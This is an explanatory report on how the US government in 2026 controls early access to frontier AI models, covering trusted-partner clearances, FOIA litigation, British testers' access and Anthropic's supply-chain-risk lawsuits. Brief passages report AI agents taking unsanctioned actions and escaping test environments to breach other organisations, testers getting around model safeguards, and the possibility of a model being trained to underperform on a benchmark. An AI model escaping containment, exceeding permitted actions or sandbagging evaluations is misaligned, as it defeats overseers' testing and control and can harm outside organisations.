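The lack of criteria drew criticism immediately. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told reporters the order was "a step in the right direction". But in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he warned that the government's role in choosing partners gave the executive "a great deal of discretion", which it could use against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a current example.

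The White House wrote in its fact sheet that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", although any choice of partners favours some companies over their rivals. An article in Tech Policy Press compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where outsiders can check the government's decisions through some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records. Officials could publish the criteria for partners while keeping the NSA's tests secret, because the eligibility rules for a hospital supplier, for example, would not reveal how well a model can hack.

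## How partners have been chosen since July 2026

On 17 July, six weeks after Trump signed the executive order, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the latest frontier models. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these decisions themselves through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One source said the government would now have to explicitly approve the partners.

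A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. The official said that companies decided the timing and scope of their releases and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. Earlier that month, an official had told Axios almost the same thing about GPT-5.6.

The official and CNBC's sources could both have been right, because the sources described who gets a model before its general release, while the official described whether and when a company may release it. For example, officials could let OpenAI choose the launch date and still keep a particular bank off the list of first users. However, the official also mentioned the "scope" of releases, which might include the choice of customers but might equally mean the number of users or the features on offer.

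Several outlets repeated the story without adding a source of their own. Quartz (2026) attributed the claims to CNBC, while The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* stated them as fact in its headline. The public evidence therefore still came from CNBC's unnamed sources until the autumn, when a lawsuit forced the government to describe some of its records.

### The messages about cleared partners

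On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the voluntary framework using the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. It narrowed its request in mid-September to four categories, including documents identifying the "trusted partners".

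On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. An agency that withholds records in a lawsuit like this still usually has to list and describe them in a document called a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which Protect Democracy has posted online.

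Of the 30 records, 28 are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September. All 28 are emails except one letter from Commerce. The government says the messages identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", and that the names come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes.

These descriptions suggest that a developer sends ONCD a list of customers, officials review it, and the government writes back with the names it has cleared. OpenAI executives gave a similar account of the GPT-5.6 preview in June, saying they had sent a list and received feedback. The earliest message dates from the day before that preview began. The Commerce letter may be the one Lutnick sent on 26 June with a list of organisations approved for Mythos 5.

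The index is better evidence than the July report because it comes from the government itself. Officials were trying to justify keeping the records secret, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their role in choosing customers, which the White House had played down. The index also shows that the government kept clearing partners after the GPT-5.6 preview ended on 9 July.

The word "cleared" suggests that developers waited for an answer before giving a customer access, but it does not show what happened to customers whom officials did not clear, so it is uncertain whether officials had a veto. Officials may have cleared every customer on every list, or a developer may have gone ahead with a customer despite an objection, in which case the government was only consulted. The government could help answer this without identifying anyone by publishing how many names developers submitted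 and how many it cleared.

Officials sent 28 messages in 12 weeks, more than two a week, so they were probably not approving one fixed list for each model. They may have cleared customers in batches as developers added them, or written separately to several developers about the same model.

Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework. The government identified one document, a draft executive order of 24 May that includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but withheld it too. Outsiders therefore still cannot see what legal basis officials believe they have for approving a private company's customers.

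### What Gold Eagle does

CNBC's July report also linked partner selection to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the White House launched the same week. Its stated purpose is to help government and companies find and fix software vulnerabilities. According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, Gold Eagle relies on industry partners to report flaws in different sectors, and the government has not disclosed who they are or what terms they accepted.

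One unnamed person told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. This is plausible because a clearinghouse learns who maintains important software and who repairs it quickly, which is useful when choosing early users. But a clearinghouse can sort reports of flaws without any power over who gets a model, and the executive order deals with the two tasks separately.

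No public document connects Gold Eagle to the approval of partners. The dates also count against the claim, since the government sent its first message about cleared partners about three weeks before it launched Gold Eagle. Developers had submitted their customer lists to ONCD. Protect Democracy requested the terms that AI companies had received for joining Gold Eagle, but the request produced no matching record. CNBC's source may have been right that the White House would approve partners but wrong about which programme would do it. Officials could also have planned to give Gold Eagle the job later.

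### The seven-page framework

The withheld records also include the framework itself, a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The date supports a White House official's statement in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

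White House staff went through the framework with companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies".

Accounts differ on how widely the administration consulted. The official told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading developers. But one of Nolan's sources said only a handful were in the briefing room, and Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left out smaller and open-source companies. There was more than one meeting that day, which may explain some of the disagreement.

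The known details of the framework come from unnamed people briefed by officials or companies. They told Axios that it covers closed-source models, whose developers do not release the weights, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

This definition may be broader than the executive order's cyber threshold, since a "national security risk" could also include help with biological weapons. The phrase may be a loose description of that threshold, or officials may have extended the procedure beyond cyber risks.

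The framework leaves out open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. A practical reason is that a partner list loses its purpose once the public has the weights. Officials could still have asked an American developer to share an open model with defenders before publishing it. The Daily Signal has since reported that the administration was considering including open models in the framework.

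Leaving them out limits what a partner list can achieve. On the day of CNBC's July report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. A voluntary American procedure has no power over a Chinese developer in any case, but cleared partners get a shorter head start as such models get closer to the frontier.

During the government preview, which lasts up to 30 days, the framework calls for keeping models in high-security environments and logging in detail who uses them. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a developer that joins the procedure could lose some use of its own model during the preview, although the limit would also reduce the risks of using an unreleased model inside the company. The rule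 more likely applies to government staff, because it appears alongside rules on storage and logging, and because the executive order required the framework to deal with insider risk when the government has a model.

Officials reportedly asked companies to share models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at this stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves less time to fix a serious problem. Officials from several offices will take part in the review.

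None of these accounts explains how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Before the meeting, Axios expected the framework to identify the partners, but afterwards its *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was still unclear who they would be. The seven pages also have to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which leaves little room for detailed rules on partners. Officials may have written such rules elsewhere, or they may be judging each organisation without set rules.

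### The autumn launches

According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release. This does not show that officials chose any other recipient.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The government was still sending developers the names of cleared partners then, so it may well have cleared some of Astra's first users. But the October letter does not identify the models, and the last message came two weeks after the rollout began. Some messages could be about Anthropic's next restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.1, or about customers that a developer added later.

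There is even less evidence about Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced it with restricted initial access on 30 September, 13 days after the last message in the index. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request on 15 September, and the government may not have searched for anything much later, so the gap is not evidence that officials had stopped clearing partners. An email linking a group of cleared customers to one of these models would settle whether officials cleared partners for that launch.

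### Companies trying to become partners

In September The Information wrote that trusted-partner membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies wanted early access to the most advanced models but did not know how the administration granted it.

The index suggests that an organisation's best route to early access was through a developer. If ONCD works from developers' customer lists, a company has to be on one of those lists before officials consider it. That would favour existing customers with large accounts, as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 did when it invited organisations that already had an account representative. A hospital software maker that has never bought from OpenAI might be a better choice for security reasons, but nobody would have nominated it.

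The government could correct for this by proposing names itself. Homeland Security, for example, could recommend some of the hospitals, banks and utilities that it must help under the executive order. It is not known whether any of the cleared partners were recommended this way. The government has said that the names come from customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed most of them.

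### Does secrecy favour large companies?

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation organised their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories, who disagree about much else in technology policy, include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left.

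They argued that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could distort the market, help those companies shape their own regulation, and entrench the use of their models. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while it considered AI legislation.

Large developers have an advantage. A company that has read the framework can plan its launch around the preview window and have its customer list ready. A smaller developer approaching the frontier may learn late that its model qualifies, and then have to delay the release or go ahead without the government's cooperation.

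Many smaller developers may never have to deal with the framework, because it doesn't cover open models and Axios' sources expected it to exclude many companies with less advanced systems. Nolan reports that some people saw being excluded as an advantage for companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. A hospital choosing software might reasonably see a government review as a sign of quality, even if officials had tested only for hacking. Nobody has yet shown that sales have shifted for this reason.

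Secrecy probably does more harm to competition among the developers' customers. Suppose two security companies sell similar products and only one gets a new model six weeks early. The other cannot tell whether officials turned it down, the developer left it off the list, or it failed to ask the right person, so it does not know what to improve before the next launch. Its competitor may gain customers in the meantime. Published criteria would give the excluded company a way to compete for early access, though companies that got it would still have an advantage.

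Another risk is that officials will reward their friends. Allen (2026) makes this argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, on Protect Democracy's case page, citing the administration's record of using its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment and its retaliation against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Allen gives no example of a customer that officials refused for political reasons, but such a refusal would be hard to detect because the criteria and the names are both secret.

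Some critics object to more than the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public. Publishing the seven pages would not satisfy either of them, but they could then argue about the actual rules.

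### Who is responsible now

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. The task force is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumer groups and providers of critical infrastructure. According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

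The announced duties do not include choosing partners. Clayton could still influence the process, because he already coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director determines which models count as covered. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the task force has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. Counted from the announcement, the deadline would be around 1 February 2027. The report would be an obvious place to specify who is in charge of the partner list.

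The testing centre, CAISI, has also moved closer to the White House. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

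The new arrangement makes the partner list harder to check, although some people hope it will bring CAISI more attention and money. The list and CAISI's test results are secret, and White House offices are involved in both. If CAISI published the results, outsiders could judge whether a model was dangerous enough to justify restricting who could use it first.

### What the government could publish

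There are good reasons to keep part of this confidential. A developer that knew the questions in the classified benchmark could train its model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. A public list of partners would show attackers which companies to break into to reach an unreleased model. Customers may not want competitors to know what they are buying, and a developer's customer list is valuable to its rivals.

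The government relied on several of these reasons in October. It told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and cited legal protections for cybersecurity information, confidential business information and internal deliberations. It said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

In October the government withheld the framework under exemptions that included the one for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August, that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of the framework in the meantime, or the official may have been speaking loosely. But if any of it was unclassified in August, the government should explain why it cannot release even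 a paragraph now.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, told the Daily Signal that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records." His argument is strongest against the claim that the framework reveals internal deliberations, because that protection normally covers the discussion before a decision, not the decision itself. It does not apply to the national security claim. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

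The coalition asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the White House might have to withhold parts of the framework. The case for publication is stronger for some of these than for others.

| Information | Would it reveal the benchmark? | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and the exact threshold | Yes | The general kinds of skill it tests |
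| Criteria for partners | No | The full criteria |
| Who decides, and by when | No | The responsible offices and deadlines |
| How to challenge a refusal | No | The full procedure |
| Rules for storing and using models | No | The main requirements, without technical details that would help an intruder |
| Names of partners | No | Totals by industry at first, and names later or with the partner's consent |

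A drawback of publishing the criteria is that applicants could tailor their applications to them. This is less of a concern when choosing partners than when testing models. A developer can make a model look less capable in a test than it is, but a company that improves its security to meet a published standard has done what the government wanted.

The government could publish what it expects of a partner and keep its assessment of a particular company private. This would resemble the treatment of banks, which Americans for Responsible Innovation used as a comparison in August. Auditors and customers know the standards a bank must meet, but they do not see everything its examiners find.

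Partner names are the hardest information to decide whether to publish. Anthropic named 11 partners when it launched Project Glasswing but did not name more than 40 others, so even a security-conscious developer does not treat every name as secret. The risk of naming partners also falls once everyone can use a model, because breaking into an early customer no longer gives an attacker special access to it. The GPT-5.6 preview ended in July, so the government could probably publish the list of cleared customers now, after asking them and OpenAI about commercial harm. For a model like Mythos Preview that never reaches the public, the names would stay sensitive for longer, and the government might be able to safely release only totals by industry.

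## Access for foreign governments and companies

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had been testing Anthropic's most capable models before release, but it did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026 for American organisations only. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The administration reportedly withdrew the request in October after British lobbying.

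### Why a US decision affects other countries

Britain has no major AI developer, so UK AISI depends on foreign companies for the models it tests. British hospitals and banks also depend on these companies if they want to use a frontier model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. If only American organizations get early access, other countries are less able to test the models or use them to defend their systems.

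For a tester, buying access after release is a poor substitute for early access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an experiment, published by UK AISI on 1 December, in which models attacked a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute ran the models with their safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

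The test was easier than a real attack because no human defenders were watching the network and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Without the institute's tests, the centre would have had to rely on what OpenAI or American officials chose to tell it.

Foreign defenders benefit from some of American partners' work. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix protects users in Britain as well as in the United States. But an American company is unlikely to search for flaws in a booking system that only British hospitals use.

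### UK AISI's access before September

UK AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had uneven access to the main restricted or newly released models of 2026.

| Model | Launch | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Before launch |
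| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Before launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None at launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Before launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, restricted | Testing by 12 October |

A minister told the House of Commons that the institute had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before its deployment, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK government warned in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that the institute had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier ones.

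In June the government again used the institute's tests to advise companies and regulators. A House of Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also showed that early access gave Britain information and time to prepare but no power to stop a release. One member said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos, including weaknesses that could reveal instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not address that claim directly.

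### The request to hold models back

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

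The Financial Times reported the exclusion the week after the launch. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of that report, quotes a British government source who said officials feared it was the start of a trend. Some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, but had no confirmation.

Politico reported a request of this kind on 24 September. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also receives developers' customer lists. The official said the government wanted to review the models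 and secure American systems before foreign partners got them, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

That claim is consistent with UK AISI's earlier tests if US agencies had tested first each time. It does not fully explain why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was already giving the model to American organisations on 1 September, so US testing had presumably finished by then. Officials may have wanted more time to repair American systems, or a wider limit on foreign access may have covered UK AISI too.

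Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. The company did say at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners. The government therefore seems to have had some influence over foreign access, even though the Commerce Department had lifted its export-control order two months earlier.

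OpenAI's actions are less clear. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, perhaps because OpenAI had shared the model before the request, or because US agencies had finished with it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5, but neither company had confirmed this link when the article was published. If the institute did not get access to Opus 5.5 before launch, it could at least study the public version afterwards, which was not possible with Mythos 5.1 because that model was available only to approved partners.

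### Lobbying and the reported reversal

British officials were worried about losing access before September. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for access. In a speech on 12 October, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said Britain had spent several weeks working with American officials and developers. He mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland.

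The Telegraph had reported the reversal a day earlier, saying developers could again give UK AISI models before release without going against the administration. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* notes that Reuters asked Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic about it and got no immediate response.

Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that Google had said it would restrict Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts. The Argon testing is good evidence that UK AISI could test a restricted American model, but weaker evidence that Washington had changed its policy, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

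Narayan also spoke of working to "retain" access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. Narayan's announcement did not name every model being tested, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

OpenAI probably cooperated with UK AISI on the December experiment with GPT-6.2 Astra, because disabling a model's safeguards normally requires the developer's help. But UK AISI might have received the model only after its release. The date OpenAI handed it over would show whether pre-release access had resumed.

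Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test new models, but he told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The European Union and foreign partners

The European Commission objected when the June order cut off foreign users. It called security a shared problem and said measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. The objection did not include a request for early access to a particular model. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

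Anthropic and the US government have each decided, at different times, whether foreign companies get access. Anthropic admitted some of them to Project Glasswing in early June, and ten days later the Commerce Department's order shut them out of Anthropic's newest models. After the order ended, Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.1 to American organisations first. A foreign security company that had joined Glasswing in June could therefore lack the newest model in September while an American competitor had it. British officials saw this as an economic risk as well as a security one.

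Other governments may also depend on Britain's tests. AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and published a joint statement with Germany in June, according to its website. If AISI shares findings with those governments, withholding a model from Britain also leaves them with less information.

### The case for limiting foreign access

Each foreign recipient is another place where someone might steal or misuse a model. Giving testers access requires particular care because they often work with reduced safeguards. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during 122 test runs in late July, and that agents reached real systems. The institute identified no resulting harm.

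This is a good reason to require secure test facilities but a weak reason to exclude foreign testers in particular, since Anthropic has admitted that agents in its own tests escaped and breached other organisations.

The Commerce Department cited another concern, diversion to foreign military intelligence, when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, attributes the administration's close oversight of OpenAI to the same fear. A company with Chinese owners or contractors might pose that risk, but UK AISI seems less likely to, because it is part of an allied government and some of its staff come from British intelligence agencies. The official who explained the September request to Politico gave a different reason, the need to secure American systems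 first.

Getting access first could also give the United States an advantage over friendly countries. A journalist argues in Semafor's *View* that a head start could be valuable for both cyber attack and defence. American agencies could fix flaws in their own networks before anyone else learned of them, or keep some secret for intelligence work. In the British case, this argument supports a short delay while US agencies test the model and make urgent repairs. It does not justify keeping the institute out indefinitely, unless officials think the institute would leak the model or Britain would use it against the United States.

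Control over access also gives Washington leverage. None of the accounts of the October reversal mentions a British concession in return, but a government may change its behaviour to keep its access without being asked. Some British politicians want Prime Minister Andy Burnham to regulate American developers more strictly, and he might hesitate if he thought Washington would respond by cutting off UK AISI.

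### The case for sharing with allies

Many countries run the same software, so a foreign company that finds a flaw may help protect Americans too. If a German manufacturer makes the controllers in an American water plant, giving it access to a model could make the plant safer. This argument applies less to UK AISI, whose main job is to test models, than to foreign companies and the British government's own security teams. Narayan said that two government pilot programs had used frontier AI to help identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities. Some may have been in products that other countries also use, but he did not give a breakdown.

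The British case more strongly supports the argument for independent testing. UK AISI's roughly 100 employees have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Claude and Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They share the results with developers, who try to fix the problems and report back. The institute could not do this for Mythos 5.1 while it had no access to the model. Its published work has also become more useful to outsiders because the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

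Countries that cannot rely on American models may look for other suppliers, and the alternatives are improving. AISI reports a lag of four to seven months for leading open-weight models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Britain has few good alternatives, however. In the June debate Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, warned against relying on Chinese open models and proposed that Britain train its own for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model trained on that budget would probably not match Mythos at finding software flaws. The minister preferred to build British strength in other parts of the industry and cited £1.6 billion of investment, including £1.1 billion for AI hardware.

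This may give Britain more bargaining power in several years, but it would not have replaced Mythos 5.1 in September. In the short term, Britain lobbied for renewed access. Interruptions may have a different effect in the longer term, because each one strengthens Technology Secretary Liz Kendall's argument in DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

### Whether other governments choose partners

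Of the governments involved in these disputes, only the United States is known to have influenced which outside organisations got a restricted model. British ministers describe UK AISI as a tester and do not mention a role for it in choosing a developer's customers. After the institute tested Mythos Preview, the British government issued a general warning to businesses, and Anthropic decided which of them could use the model. Britain can choose which of its own departments try frontier AI, as any large customer can.

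Britain may make testing compulsory. eWeek reports that Narayan has defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. In the June debate, the member who criticised Fable's release wanted UK AISI to have the power to delay or prevent dangerous launches.

Even the power to decide whether a model reached the British market would not make Britain a selector in the American sense, because ministers could use it without deciding which companies got the model first. A rule that developers must register a model before launch would be weaker still, since it need not involve early-access partners. Britain would become a selector if, for example, ministers told Anthropic which banks could have Mythos before its general release.

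## Whether a company can refuse

Executive Order 14409 does not require a developer to show the government a model or to accept the partners officials suggest. Its text in the Federal Register lists things developers "would be able to" do under the voluntary framework and sets no penalty for doing none of them. The Next Web also concludes that companies can decline without punishment.

Lawyers who advise companies on the order are less sure that a company can refuse. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Wiley (2026), in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, thinks participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to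 its reputation. Both wrote before the agencies had finished the framework, and neither gave an example of a developer that had suffered for staying out.

How free a company is to refuse therefore depends largely on what officials could do to it under other laws. Their main options are export controls, federal contracts, a supply-chain-risk designation, and the Defense Production Act.

### Export controls

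In June, the Commerce Department used its export-licensing power to issue an order against Anthropic, and Anthropic complied. That power covers only foreign recipients and may not extend to online use, so it is a weak basis for keeping a model from an American hospital. But the June order led Anthropic to cut off its American customers too, so a developer arguing with officials about an American partner would still have reason to fear a similar order.

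### Federal contracts

The government can choose its suppliers and bargain over terms like any other customer. It also buys enough that losing its business can hurt a company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far officials tried to take this power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute.

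The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

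On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and everyone affiliated with the department. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

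President Trump responded the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave some of them six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

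Some agencies cut off Claude within hours. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, and one of its partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The judge in the California case, Rita Lin, accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic but ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order what she called a "secondary boycott" by other companies. Officials also cannot use purchasing decisions to punish a contractor for its speech, although courts give the government more leeway as a customer than as a regulator.

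### The supply-chain-risk designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's sensitive national security systems, and section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic filed two lawsuits because, according to its court brief, it had to challenge the designations separately (Anthropic, 2026).

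| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
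| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

The Pentagon's case in California rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department tests each new version first. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might hide harmful changes in a future version.

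Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned anything of the kind. She also thought officials had not acted as if they believed it did. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". By April, the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

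The judge ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Section 3252 also bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar, and it did not stop Judge Lin from deciding the case. But if the government were more secretive about a designation, the developer might have to contest the bar before it could argue anything else.

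Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did accept that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm".

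In September the same court upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list.

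The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech had led the Pentagon to act. Judge Lin thought the government had failed to show that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and officials first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, since it had never punished Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy about AI safety.

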